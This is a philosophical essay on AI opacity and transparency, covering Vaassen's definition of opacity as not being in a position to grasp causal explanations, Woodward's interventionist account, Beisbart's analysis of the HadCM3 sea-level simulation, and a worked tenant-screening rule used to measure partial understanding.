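# AI opacity and transparency as degrees of grasping the causal explanations of outcomes

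## The definition and the ideas it rests on

An AI system is opaque when people cannot find out why it produces the outcomes it does, and transparent when they can. This matters most when software helps to decide something about a person, such as bail, a medical diagnosis or a job. Suppose a program scores a woman's job application and rejects it, and she asks why. A human committee might tell her that her references were unconvincing. But if the developers used machine learning, nobody wrote down the scoring rule. A training procedure adjusted the program, example by example, until its scores fitted a large set of past applications. Even the people who built the program may well be unable to tell her why it rejected her.

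Bram Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, proposed a definition that closely fits her situation. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is "not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes". It is transparent to the extent that the person is in a position to grasp them. Opacity and transparency are therefore opposite directions on a single scale, and on this account calling a program opaque only makes sense in relation to a particular person.

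### Opaque to whom, and about what

Paul Humphreys had already defined opacity relative to a person in 2009. His definition, which *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes, concerns what a given agent knows about a process at a given time. Defining opacity this way is useful in practice because people can fail to understand a system for different reasons. An institution may withhold information about its software, the person may lack the expertise to follow an existing explanation, or the program may be too complicated for even the best-trained human to understand. Vaassen mentions all three. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that people could understand in principle, though not always in practice, from systems that no human, developer or user, is in a position to understand.

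The same obstacles help clarify what "in a position to" means. The applicant needs access to the explanation, enough background knowledge to make sense of it, and the capacity to follow it, but she doesn't need to have used any of these. If the employer publishes a clear explanation of every decision on a page she has never opened, the program is still transparent to her. Someone who could follow the explanation after ten minutes' reading seems to be in a position to grasp it, while someone who would first need a degree in statistics seems not to be, but the definition sets no cutoff between them. Perhaps how much a person would first have to learn is best treated as another matter of degree.

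Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, also treat transparency as a relation, but to a role instead of an individual. Candidates, recruiters and auditors each have legitimate questions that arise from their rights and duties, and a system is transparent to a role to the degree that its structure contains what is needed to answer that role's questions. The researchers tested this approach on a recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before deployment. They deliberately set aside whether the person asking can understand the answer, because good teaching doesn't help if the information is missing. It is fair to put the information first, but a tool could then count as transparent to candidates even if none of them could understand the answers. By Vaassen's definition, it would be opaque to them all.

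A has to be able to explain a particular outcome, such as a rejection or a score. She may know who built the program and what data they used, and still have no explanation of her own result. She does not have to explain the part of the world that the program is about. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, illustrates this with a flagpole. The height of the pole causes the length of its shadow, not the reverse. Yet if an algorithm calculates heights from shadows, the length of the shadow explains its output. Similarly, if a low score were due entirely to a gap in employment, the gap would be the right explanation of the score, even if it had no bearing on how well the woman would do the job.

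### Causes as things that make a difference

Vaassen's notion of "causal explanation" is a simplified version of philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory. X causally explains Y if changing X, while leaving Y's other causes alone, goes with a change in Y or its probability. So weak references explain the rejection if better references, in an otherwise identical application, would have got the woman the job or improved her odds.

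The proviso about the other causes excludes mere correlations. When air pressure falls, the needle of a barometer drops and a storm often follows. Seeing the needle drop is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down with a finger doesn't make a storm more likely. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, "do" marks a value that someone has set rather than observed. P(storm | needle low) is greater than P(storm), but P(storm | do(needle low)) equals P(storm).

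The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the conditions an intervention on X must meet to show whether X causes Y. The intervention alone must determine the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as happens when taking a pill makes patients better through a placebo effect although the drug in it does nothing. Whatever causes the intervention must not affect Y by such a route either, and the intervention must leave Y's other causes unchanged.

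To apply this to the job applicant, suppose the program rates references from 0 to 5, doubles the rating, adds the applicant's years of experience, and accepts anyone who reaches 10. The woman has a rating of 2 and four years' experience, so she scores 8. If her rating were 3 and nothing else changed, she would score 10 and get the job. Her references are therefore a cause of the rejection. Suppose also that many unsuccessful applicants use the same dated CV template, because the careers office that hands it out also gives bad advice about referees. The template would then predict rejection quite well, but switching to another one would not change an applicant's score.

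Whether a cause affects the result, and by how much, depends on the rest of the application. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore defines a causal effect relative to a background B, as the difference between the value Y would take in B if someone set X to x and the value it would take in B if they set X to x′. If an applicant has one year of experience instead of four, raising her reference rating from 2 to 3 raises her score from 5 to 7, and the program still rejects her. If she has ten years, she passes the threshold whatever her references say. References are still a causal factor in the program's decisions, because changing them changes the result in some circumstances.

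On this theory, absences can also be causes. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, since watering would have saved it. Theories that require a transfer of energy or momentum from cause to effect have trouble with such cases. These cases are common among rejections, which are often caused by a missing certificate or a reference that never arrived.

In Woodward's full definition, which Buijsman quotes and applies to algorithms, an explanation consists of a generalization connecting values of X with values of Y and a statement of the value that X actually had. Both must be at least roughly true. The generalization must yield the outcome that occurred and correctly give a different outcome for at least one other value of X. Every explanation therefore answers at least one what-if question, a question about what the outcome would have been if something had been different. Facts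 that don't help answer such a question are not part of the explanation. For example, the colour of a charged wire does not help explain the electric field around it, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

Buijsman uses the definition to criticize a popular style of automated explanation that offers a single counterfactual and no generalization, such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan." Buijsman argues that this sounds explanatory because the hearer fills in her own rule about income and borrowing, which may be wrong. When no rule suggests itself, the counterfactual explains very little. For example, a window broken by a baseball would have survived if the Earth had been massive enough, because the ball would have dropped short. A person who hears only that the Earth's mass would have made a difference learns next to nothing about why the window broke.

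### Why the code does not matter

None of this refers to the inside of the program. Vaassen points out that it does not matter how the system encodes the importance of references, as long as their quality and the probability of getting the job depend on each other in the right way. The code may not mention references anywhere. In a neural network it very probably does not, because whatever the training has captured about persuasive letters is spread across many numerical weights, and no single weight stands for "convincing reference". The letters are still a cause, because replacing them with better ones changes the result, which is enough for causation on an interventionist view.

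Mechanists hold that to explain something is to describe the parts and steps that bring it about, and many of them regard a bare link between input and output as at best a sketch of an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a randomized trial, which can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. Interventionists can agree about the trial and still hold that the drug explains the recovery. They accept abstract factors as causes just as they accept concrete ones, and they count an account of a computation as causal if it correctly describes how the outputs would vary under interventions on the inputs. Part of this dispute is about who is asking. A programmer who has to repair the system needs to know the steps, while the applicant needs to know what she would have to change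 to get a different decision, and the interventionist view seems better suited to her purposes.

Another objection concerns the word "causal." According to *Deep opacity and AI*, people who ask "why?" about an automated decision want reasons that justify it as well as an account of what caused it. This objection has some force, because the woman who learns that her application failed because of her references may go on to ask whether references should carry so much weight, and information about causes will not settle that. But she can hardly contest the weight given to references until she knows that they decided the outcome, so she seems to need the causal explanation first.

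### What it takes to grasp an explanation

On Vaassen's working account, which is admittedly simplified, grasping the causal explanation of an outcome means knowing what caused it and understanding how changes in those causes go with changes in the outcome. It does not require knowing the mechanism in between. A man turning the volume knob on a radio can understand that the sound gets louder in proportion to the turn, predict what a quarter-turn will do, and get the volume he wants. He then grasps why the radio is loud, even if he has no idea what is behind the knob.

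The account is close to one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) attributes to the philosopher Stephen Grimm. On Grimm's view, a person who understands something has a kind of movable map of it in mind, so when one part changes, she can anticipate which others will change and which will not. Mechanics who understand engines can do this with an engine they have never seen. Other philosophers think the role of special mental powers is overstated. Kareem Khalifa, for example, accepts that understanding involves abilities but thinks they are no different from those used in ordinary scientific knowledge. The definition of opacity requires only that the person has the abilities, so it does not depend on whether they are special.

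A definition based on grasp must distinguish grasping an explanation from reciting it. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a biology student who has memorized the formulas for "effective population", an adjusted population size that makes simple models of breeding more accurate. The student chooses the right formula, gets the right answer and, having learned it all from a competent teacher, knows the explanation, but has no idea why the model needs a number other than the real population. Strevens concludes that people can know an explanation and grasp it only in part, and proposes that grasping a property means being able to recognize instances of it.

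An applicant who reads in a rejection letter that her references were unconvincing therefore knows the cause of her rejection, but she can do very little with that knowledge if she can't tell a convincing reference from an unconvincing one. With the right background, a single word may be enough of an explanation. In Grimm's example, a colleague turns up late and says "traffic". The hearer already knows how traffic delays people and needs no further detail.

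Feeling that one understands a system is a poor guide to whether one does. The psychologist Frank Keil has documented that people readily believe they know how a helicopter stays up or how the pedals drive a bicycle, and that they are often badly wrong. Asking people to predict what a system will do is a better test. Buijsman discusses a 2021 experiment of this kind by van der Waa and colleagues, which used a system that advised on insulin doses. Participants who saw two examples for each piece of advice did no better than participants who saw no explanation, both at naming the factor that mattered and at predicting the system's behaviour. Participants who saw a rule did better at naming the factor, but no better at prediction. By the standard of the volume knob, they had half of what grasp requires, because they knew the cause but could not say how the outcome would change with it. The experimenters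 suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each covered only one decision.

### How opacity comes in degrees

The phrase "to the extent that" makes opacity and transparency matters of degree, and the degree can vary in several ways. A person may understand some outcomes but not others, as when a recruiter understands why the program rejects people without a required licence but not why it ranks everyone else as it does. She may also know only some of the causal factors behind a single outcome, as the applicant would if she knew that references counted but not that experience did. Vaassen mentions both of these. On the account of grasp, the degree also depends on how precisely she knows the pattern. Under the invented rule above, the applicant might know only that better references help, or she might know that one more point for references is worth two more years of experience, and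 that with her four years a rating of 3 would have been enough.

On Woodward's theory, one explanation is deeper than another if it lets us answer more what-if questions about the same outcome. Galileo's law, v = gt, gives the speed of a falling body from the time it has been falling. With Newton's law of gravitation, a physicist can also work out how the speed would differ if the Earth had another mass or the body fell from very far up, so Newton's law is deeper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Generalizations also differ in the range of conditions under which they hold. Under Hooke's law, the force exerted by a spring is proportional to its extension, but this fails when the spring is stretched too far. Similarly, a recruiter's sense of how a hiring program behaves may be accurate for ordinary applications but useless for unusual ones.

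Although transparency comes in degrees, people also call systems transparent without specifying a degree. *Explicating objectual understanding*, which concerns the understanding of whole subjects, grades understanding by how well a person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified her commitment to it is. Above a certain threshold, we can say without qualification that she understands. Calling a system "transparent" without qualification could likewise mean that its transparency is above a threshold.

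*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* uses a different scale, taking from the philosopher Hendrik Kempt the idea that opacity is the degree of unknown elements in a machine. By that standard, a radio is very opaque to most of its listeners, and a large neural network is opaque to everybody. Vaassen's definition, read strictly, would also count the applicant's ignorance of several billion weights against the program's transparency to her, even if she could tell how its outcomes depend on its inputs. The definition refers to causal explanations without restriction, and the weights in a neural network are causes of its outcomes, since altering them would alter the outcomes.

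### Explanations that do not help

Vaassen rules out this reading by adding that not all causal explanations help people understand an outcome or interest them. An explanation may include so many causes that it confuses the person who receives it, as a printout of all the weights surely would. Or it may include too little, like telling the applicant that she received a rejection letter because she applied.

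The thin explanation is true, and it passes Woodward's test, since the woman would not have been rejected if she hadn't applied. Hitchcock and Woodward give similar examples in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* that count as explanations but are shallow: the salt dissolved because someone placed it in water, and the car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. These explanations are shallow because they answer few what-if questions. From "You applied," the woman can learn what would have happened if she hadn't applied, but not what would have happened if she had applied with better references.

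Counting the what-if questions an explanation answers is much less help when the explanation contains too much. A printout of the weights, together with the arithmetic that turns them into a score, would answer far more of these questions than any explanation the applicant could use. Critics of Woodward, including Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, have objected more generally that if answering more what-if questions makes an explanation better, the most detailed explanation should always be the best. Woodward has replied, and his theory of explanation may survive the objection. It would still be a mistake to use depth in his sense to measure how transparent a system is to a particular person, who has limited time and patience.

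### Explanations before the decision

Causal explanations can be hypothetical as well as after the fact. An adviser can warn a student that if she applied now, her application would fail because she hasn't completed her degree. This can be true and worth knowing even if she never applies. Specialists in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for explaining what AI systems do, might classify all the explanations discussed so far as "post hoc", or after the fact. Vaassen considers that label misleading because it leaves out hypothetical explanations. These help people plan, for example by showing someone which factors will count before she applies for a job. Vaassen's moral case for transparency depends heavily on them because it rests on people's ability to shape their own lives.

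Woodward's definition of causal explanation includes a generalization, so an explanation can apply to people the program has not assessed. A rule that connects references and experience with acceptance applies both to a woman who has been rejected and to her younger sister, who will not apply for another two years. A remark about the older sister's score, without a rule, does not help the younger one. So a program can be opaque to people it has never assessed, even if the employer explains each rejection to the person concerned.

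Suppose one applicant can name every factor that affects the score but doesn't know whether any of them raises or lowers it, while another knows exactly what references do but doesn't know that experience counts. The definition doesn't settle whether the program is more opaque to the first or the second, or whether both can be placed on a single scale. It also doesn't specify which causal explanations are relevant. Vaassen suggests starting from what people need to know to pursue their own goals. That may be the right place to start for job applicants, but an auditor or an engineer will want different explanations of the same rejection. We can't settle the question of degree before the question of relevance, because we have to decide which causes count before we can count the ones a person knows.

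## A climate simulation whose steps can be checked but whose result is not understood

Gregory and Lowe (2000), in *Predictions of global and regional sea-level rise using AOGCMs*, predicted that the sea would rise by a global average of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The number came from HadCM3, a climate model developed at the UK Met Office, under a standard scenario for greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists chose HadCM3's equations and wrote them into a program, whereas the hiring program learned its rules from examples. According to *HadCM3 Workflow*, a guide by the BRIDGE research group at the University of Bristol, the scientific code is about 500,000 lines long. Even the people who built HadCM3 would find it very hard to explain why the answer was 0.44 and not, say, 0.32, so opacity does not come only from rules that nobody has written down.

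Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, uses this number to test what philosophers have meant by opacity. The outcome to explain is that the sea rises by 0.44 metres in the HadCM3 model, whether or not the real sea will do the same.

The size of the calculation is part of the difficulty. HadCM3 divides the atmosphere into a grid of 96 longitudes, 73 latitudes and 19 levels, or about 133,000 points, and advances in half-hour steps. A simulation from 1990 to 2100 takes nearly two million steps, which means about 250 billion updates to points in the atmosphere. A person checking one update every second, nonstop, would need about 8,000 years.

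### Too many steps to know

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if she does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. In a 2004 book, he had already attributed the opacity of simulations to people's inability to inspect most of their steps directly. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, quotes that book's corresponding account of transparency, in which a person can break the path from input to output into steps and find each of them acceptable, both alone and in combination with the others. Computers work too fast for people to do this, and Humphreys concludes that simulations are essentially opaque to human beings. A post on the blog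 Crooked Timber (2026) applies the idea of opacity to large language models, because neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an answer in real time.

Beisbart objects that two terms in this definition, "know" and "epistemically relevant", are unclear. Knowing a step could mean knowing that it exists, what it is for, what its inputs and outputs were, or whether it was correct. As for relevance, Humphreys says in a footnote that it depends on the kind of process, and he gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Beisbart replies that the same process can be the object of many different inquiries, and that what is relevant depends on the aim of the inquiry. Relevance can't just depend on the person's own interests either, because HadCM3 would then stop being opaque to anyone who didn't care how it worked.

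This leads to a dilemma, because we can divide a simulation into steps of almost any size. If each step is the calculation of the whole climate for one date, the steps seem relevant, but there are few enough that a scientist can know them by reading the output. If each step is a single addition, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Humphreys himself accepts that leaving out detail can improve understanding, and that scientists may be able to trust an instrument without knowing everything that happens inside it. With either choice of step, the simulation does not count as opaque in his sense.

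In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) repair the definition by treating the simulation as an argument. Its premises are the starting conditions and the model's assumptions, and its conclusion is the outcome. The "relevant elements" are then the steps of a justification. To know them, a person must have access to each step and be able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. How much she has to check depends on what she already knows. A programmer who understands the basic circuits of a processor can write a program in machine code that prints "hello world" and justify everything the machine does without working through every circuit again. That process is not opaque to her, but she would run out of time before she had checked all the steps of HadCM3.

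The idea of surveying comes from mathematics. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, they used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that no human could survey such a proof. Beisbart grants that this version avoids the dilemma, because nobody can check the whole simulation by hand, however we divide it up.

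Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can trust outcomes they can't survey if the method is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the program, checks on whether the outcome holds up when assumptions vary, the record of earlier simulations, and the judgment of experts. Such evidence gives good reason to believe that HadCM3 gives 0.44, but it does little to explain why. Beisbart adds that simulation scientists already called the task of showing that a program solves its equations correctly "verification", and already knew that they couldn't do it by hand. Instead, they run the program on problems with known solutions.

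### Susan, who has checked everything

Beisbart then imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Under both earlier definitions, nothing is opaque to her. But suppose a variable v rises above 1 at some step because, one step earlier, v was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. Susan knows those three earlier values, along with billions of others, and knows that the arithmetic is right, but she may not see that these three explain the rise. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if a particular computation had gone wrong.

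The point about what would have happened if a value had been different is the weaker of the two. If Susan can check 250 billion updates, she can presumably redo them with one number changed. Beisbart is right that calculating a new case is a further ability, which neither knowing nor checking the old values provides. That shows that checking differs from understanding, but not that Susan must lack understanding. Her failure to see which values mattered is more convincing evidence that she does, because she already has all the values and a few billion more would not obviously help her see it.

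Something similar happens to real engineers. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the designers of a neural network have full access to its learning process and may still not understand how it learns, so limited access can't be the whole problem. Simple rules don't guarantee understanding either. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules about their neighbours, but Beisbart notes that it is very hard to understand how the patterns on the grid arise.

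### Knowing why and understanding why

Beisbart thinks Susan lacks an understanding of why the outcome arose, which he distinguishes from merely knowing why. Knowing why the model's sea rose by 0.44 metres means knowing an explanation of the rise. He gives three explanations, each at a different level of description.

A physical explanation starts from the initial state of the computer's hardware and applies the laws that govern its circuits to derive the final state. Someone then has to translate that state into a statement about the sea. A computational explanation starts from the initial values and applies the algorithm to derive the result, assuming the hardware worked properly. Both explanations contain far too much detail for a person to know.

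A representational explanation is about the climate in the model. It needs three premises: the model climate's starting state, the equations that determine how it changes, and the claim that the program solves those equations closely enough. The scientists know the first two because they chose them, and verification supports the third. They can also see that the outcome was 0.44. So they know why the model's sea rose by that much, and other people can know it too by taking their word.

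This explanation provides very little insight. The climate started in a certain state, changed according to certain equations, and ended up where those equations led. It is a little like telling the rejected job applicant that the program applied its rule to her application. Beisbart acknowledges this, which is why he thinks that opacity must concern understanding as well as knowledge.

He draws on the philosopher Alison Hills's account of understanding, which lists six abilities a person needs in order to understand why something is so. If p is the outcome and q is its explanation, the person must be able to follow someone else's explanation of p, explain p in their own words, conclude p from q, and supply q when given p. In a slightly different case, with outcome p* and explanation q*, the person must also be able to conclude p* from q* and supply q* when given p*.

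Beisbart thinks that scientists who know the representational explanation have every ability except the two that involve a different case. The first is to infer how far the sea would rise if someone changed HadCM3's cloud scheme, the part of the model that describes how clouds behave. Scientists can't work this out on paper because the equations have no exact solution, and approximating one by hand would take too many steps or steps that are too hard. The second, which is no easier, is to say which change to the clouds or the starting conditions would have reduced the rise from 0.44 metres to 0.32. Explaining the result in terms of the computations or the hardware makes matters worse.

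He is perhaps too generous about one of the other abilities. The scientists can "conclude" p from q only because they have already seen p, since nobody could get from the equations to 0.44 without a computer either. But his main point still holds, and it fits Vaassen's account of grasp closely, because the inferences that fail are answers to what-if questions.

Scientists still understand some things about the number. Gregory and Lowe attribute 60% of the rise, or about 26 centimetres, to the expansion of sea water as it warms, and the rest to melting glaciers and small ice-caps. They also ran an older version of the model, HadCM2, which gave 0.48 metres. The newer version gives a lower figure mainly because its greenhouse gases trap slightly less energy, so its ocean takes up less heat and expands less. A reader who learns this can say roughly why the number is below 0.48, but not how much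 it would change if the clouds were different.

### Running the model again

An obvious objection is that scientists can find this out by changing the clouds and running the program again. Climate scientists often run experiments of this kind. In *Understanding projections of sea level rise*, Lowe and Gregory (2006) used HadCM3 for idealised experiments on the effects of rising carbon dioxide. They found that changes in the ocean's salt content hardly affect the global average sea level, but affect regional sea levels almost as much as temperature does. Changes in the flow of heat, fresh water and wind stress at the surface each produced a distinct regional pattern, and wind mattered most. These experiments are interventions, and the two scientists understood their model's sea better after running them.

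Beisbart agrees that reruns help, but denies that they make a simulation less opaque. Each run takes a great deal of computing time, so scientists without access to that time can't find the answer, and those with access have to wait for it. His definition of opacity requires only that understanding be difficult, and needing so much computing time makes it difficult.

This reply is now much weaker for HadCM3. BRIDGE reports that the model simulates 100 years a day on 28 processor cores, so the period from 1990 to 2100 takes a little over a day, and a hundred variations would take less than four months on one such machine. *The BRIDGE HadCM3 family of climate models* (Valdes, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) puts the model's speed at up to 1,000 times that of some newer ones. The reply is stronger for those newer models, although people have found ways to save time there too. *SamudrACE* (Duncan,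 Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that was trained to imitate a different climate model and can simulate 1,500 years a day on a single graphics processor. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (Wu, 2026) describes another imitation, which runs roughly 40 times faster than the original and reproduces patterns such as El Niño, but does less well on the rarest and most extreme rainfall.

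Both of these fast imitations, however, learned from simulations of the climate before industrialization, so questions about rising emissions fall outside their training data. A system that has learned only from a model's output also has no separate cloud scheme for a scientist to change. Nobody wrote its rules, and it may well be harder to understand than HadCM3.

A better reason to doubt that reruns are enough is that each one answers a single what-if question. Beisbart cites a 2007 study in which Matthew Collins and colleagues varied some of HadCM3's settings, such as how readily substances spread through the ocean. They found only small changes in the warming and in how efficiently the ocean took up heat, and said the next stage would be to understand why. They had answered their what-if questions but had not yet found the pattern behind the answers. The man with the radio learns how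 the volume knob works after a few turns because the pattern is so simple. A scientist may run HadCM3 a hundred times and still not see the pattern in the results.

Perhaps she could learn the pattern with practice. Johannes Lenhard, a philosopher of simulation, has suggested that scientists can learn how a model behaves by running it many times and looking at pictures of the output. Beisbart replies that this takes even more computing time and mostly teaches scientists the direction of a change, not its size. They may learn that increasing one variable brings more rain, but not how much more. He also says that a fuller understanding would cover what happens when the hardware fails or someone implements the method differently. Beisbart seems right about size, which matters to anyone deciding how high to build a sea wall. His demand about hardware seems excessive, because someone who asks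 why the model's sea rose by 0.44 metres is not usually asking about hardware failures.

Beisbart leaves open one further reply, that humans could use more simulations to understand a simulation. This seems odd if the question is how well humans understand simulations. But some philosophers think that a scientist and her computer can form a single knower, and scientists already use computers to verify their programs. If we count the scientist and computer as one knower, it is no longer clear what it would mean for a simulation to be opaque to that knower.

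### Opacity as difficulty

In Beisbart's own definition, an application of a method, such as one run of HadCM3, is opaque to the extent that it is difficult for average scientists to know and to understand why its outcome arose. The method as a whole is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are, so an unusual case with an easy solution does not count. The average scientists have just built the simulation and run it for the first time, so they know its variables, its equations and how the program implements them.

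In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro derives degrees of opacity from Humphreys's definitions, even though these seem to rule degrees out, since a single unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. A process becomes less opaque to a person as she learns more about it. At any given time, it will be more opaque to one person than to another if their knowledge or abilities differ, and one process can be more opaque than another to the same person. If a person's nature prevents her from ever knowing all the relevant elements, the opacity can't fall below a certain minimum for her, but it can still vary above that minimum.

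San Pedro also argues that scientists can lower the opacity of a process by changing it, and illustrates this with a pendulum. If L is the length of the pendulum, g the acceleration due to gravity and θ the angle from the vertical, the motion follows the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

Standard methods won't solve this, San Pedro says, so a scientist has a computer approximate the motion numerically. On Humphreys's view, the result is then essentially opaque to her. But when the swings are small, sin θ is almost equal to θ. At 10 degrees, the two differ by about half a percent. Replacing one with the other gives an equation that she can solve on paper:

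θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t),

where θ₀ is the angle from which the pendulum starts. Now she can do what nobody can do with HadCM3. If someone makes the pendulum four times as long, each swing will take twice as long. If she wants each swing to take half the time, she must cut the length to a quarter. Those are the two inferences about different cases that Hills requires, one in each direction.

She is now using a formula, and one might object that this is no longer simulation. San Pedro answers that "simulation" can cover the whole process of choosing a model, simplifying it and working out the numbers, and that calculating values from a formula is not so different from calculating them step by step. The label probably doesn't matter much here, because she now understands why the pendulum moves as it does, which is what she wanted.

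A more serious worry is that simplifying may only move the opacity elsewhere. The scientist needs to know that the simplification is allowed, and if she takes this on trust, she has replaced an opaque calculation with opaque expertise. If she then applies the formula to a pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees, she will expect the usual period, when the true one is about 18% longer. San Pedro accepts that simplifying can reduce opacity while making the model less certain, and that scientists therefore have to balance the two.

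The example also casts some doubt on Humphreys's claim that exact solutions would make the opacity of simulations disappear. The full pendulum equation has an exact solution in terms of elliptic functions, but it explains very little to someone unfamiliar with these functions. No comparably good simplification is available for HadCM3. San Pedro's account allows for this, since opacity can fall without vanishing and complex systems seldom reduce to something a person can solve on paper.

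### The average scientist and the person who asks

Beisbart defines opacity relative to the average scientist. He chooses this standard because philosophers who call simulations opaque want to make a claim about simulations in general, and because a method that is hard for the average scientist will be even harder for everyone else. He deliberately excludes scientists who understand a program much better because they have run it so often. Humphreys, San Pedro and Vaassen instead define opacity relative to a particular person. On their view, HadCM3 can be less opaque to Lowe and Gregory after their experiments than before, and more opaque to a town planner who finds the figure of 0.44 metres in a report. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) also allows that an algorithm may be opaque to only some of its users.

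To compare the opacity of machine learning and simulation, we need to hold the person constant, so it is useful to ask what an average scientist can understand. But that is the wrong standard when someone has to live with a decision. Suppose an employer scores applications with a ten-line rule and keeps it secret. The people who wrote the rule understand every score, so the method is hardly opaque by Beisbart's definition, but it may be almost completely opaque to the applicants by Vaassen's.

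The two definitions also differ in the kind of explanation they require. Vaassen's is limited to causal explanations, while Beisbart treats an explanation as an inference that leads to the outcome, and wants his account to apply to any method. This makes little difference for HadCM3. The starting conditions and the cloud scheme are causal factors on the interventionist view, because changing them would change the height of the model's sea. The difference could matter for a program that searches for an even prime number greater than 2 and never finds one. The best explanation is that every such number is divisible by 2, and nobody can intervene on that. Someone could change the program to search the odd numbers and learn that it finds plenty of primes, but they still would not know why it found none among the even ones. This gap in Vaassen's definition is small, because the definition is about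 decisions such as rejections and risk scores, and people usually want to know what caused those.

The remaining difference is between finding something difficult and not being in a position to grasp it. It bears on Beisbart's objection to Humphreys that ignorance alone is not opacity. By Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to anyone who doesn't know all its relevant elements, even if she could easily look them up. Beisbart thinks opacity can't be the reason for her ignorance "unless there is a barrier to her knowing or understanding that thing", so he treats opacity as a tendency to resist knowledge and understanding. He doesn't require that understanding be impossible, because then nobody could ever overcome opacity.

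Vaassen's phrase "in a position to" avoids the simplest version of this objection, since a person who merely hasn't read an available explanation is still in a position to grasp it. But secrecy and a lack of training do count as barriers. Beisbart might reply that secrecy is a fact about the employer or the laboratory and a lack of training is a fact about the person, so neither makes the method itself opaque. That seems reasonable for a scientific method. It is less persuasive when the question is whether a particular person can find out why she got a particular outcome, because either barrier will stop her.

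Vaassen's definition sets no limit on effort, which matters a great deal for HadCM3. A researcher at Bristol can use HadCM3 to find out by the next evening what a different cloud scheme would do. With a few years of experiments, she might come to understand much of how the model's sea responds. If any amount of work is allowed, she is already in a position to grasp a good deal, and the model counts as fairly transparent to her on the day she first runs it, but it is deeply opaque to her if she is allowed only an afternoon. The definition therefore has to limit the effort somehow, and once it does, it partly measures how difficult the outcome is to understand.

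## A tenant-screening rule and the measurement of partial knowledge

A rule with three yes-or-no conditions is small enough for someone to list everything a person does or doesn't understand about it, which is impossible for a model as large as HadCM3. Even so, partial knowledge of the rule is surprisingly hard to measure.

Suppose a letting agency uses a program to screen applicants for a flat. An applicant gets 2 points for a sufficient income, 2 points for having no arrears on her record, and 1 point for a landlord's reference. The program accepts anyone with at least 3 points. One applicant has a sufficient income, but she once fell behind with her rent and has no reference. She scores 2, and the program rejects her.

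With three conditions, there are eight possible profiles:

| Sufficient income | No arrears | Reference | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 | reject |
| no | no | yes | 1 | reject |
| no | yes | no | 2 | reject |
| yes | no | no | 2 | reject (the applicant) |
| no | yes | yes | 3 | accept |
| yes | no | yes | 3 | accept |
| yes | yes | no | 4 | accept |
| yes | yes | yes | 5 | accept |

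The program accepts four of the eight profiles, those that meet at least two of the three conditions. Each condition changes the decision when, and only when, exactly one of the other two holds. So a reference has the same effect on decisions as a clean record, although it earns half as many points. If the agency gave 1 point for each condition and required 2, every decision would stay the same.

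An applicant who knows only the points can infer from her rejection that 2 points are not enough, but she could easily misjudge how many she needs. If she guesses 4, she will think a reference is useless to her, when in fact it would get her the flat.

### Counting what-if questions

On Vaassen's account, grasping an outcome includes understanding how it changes when its causes change. An obvious way to test this is to ask a person what the program would decide for each profile and count the correct answers. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, propose a test of this kind for people's understanding of technology. They cite the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who wrote that "correct what-if inferences provide a natural measure of understanding". On this view, a person understands more if she can draw more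 of these inferences and draw them more precisely.

Suppose the program has rejected four people with the same file as the applicant. Ruth expects it to reject everyone. Tom thinks only the record counts, and Nadia thinks only the reference does. Piet knows the rule.

Ruth is right about the four profiles that the program rejects, so she gets 4 out of 8. Tom gets 6. He wrongly expects the program to accept someone who has only a clean record, and to reject someone with a sufficient income and a reference. Nadia also gets 6, because she is wrong about someone who has only a reference and about someone with a sufficient income and a clean record. Piet gets all 8. One of the eight questions is about their own profile, and they already know that answer. Without it, the scores are 3, 5, 5 and 7 out of 7, and the order stays the same.

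Suppose arrears stay on the record for six years, but a landlord would write a reference within a week. Tom concludes he has to wait six years. Nadia asks her old landlord for a letter, applies again with 3 points, and gets the flat. Her theory of the program is as wrong as Tom's, but her mistakes are about other people's applications.

The count can also mislead because it gives every case equal weight. A rejected applicant who thinks that only income matters would also get 6 out of 8. But on her theory the program should have accepted her, so she can't explain the one outcome she wanted to understand. Woodward's definition of explanation requires a generalization that yields the actual outcome, so it excludes her theory.

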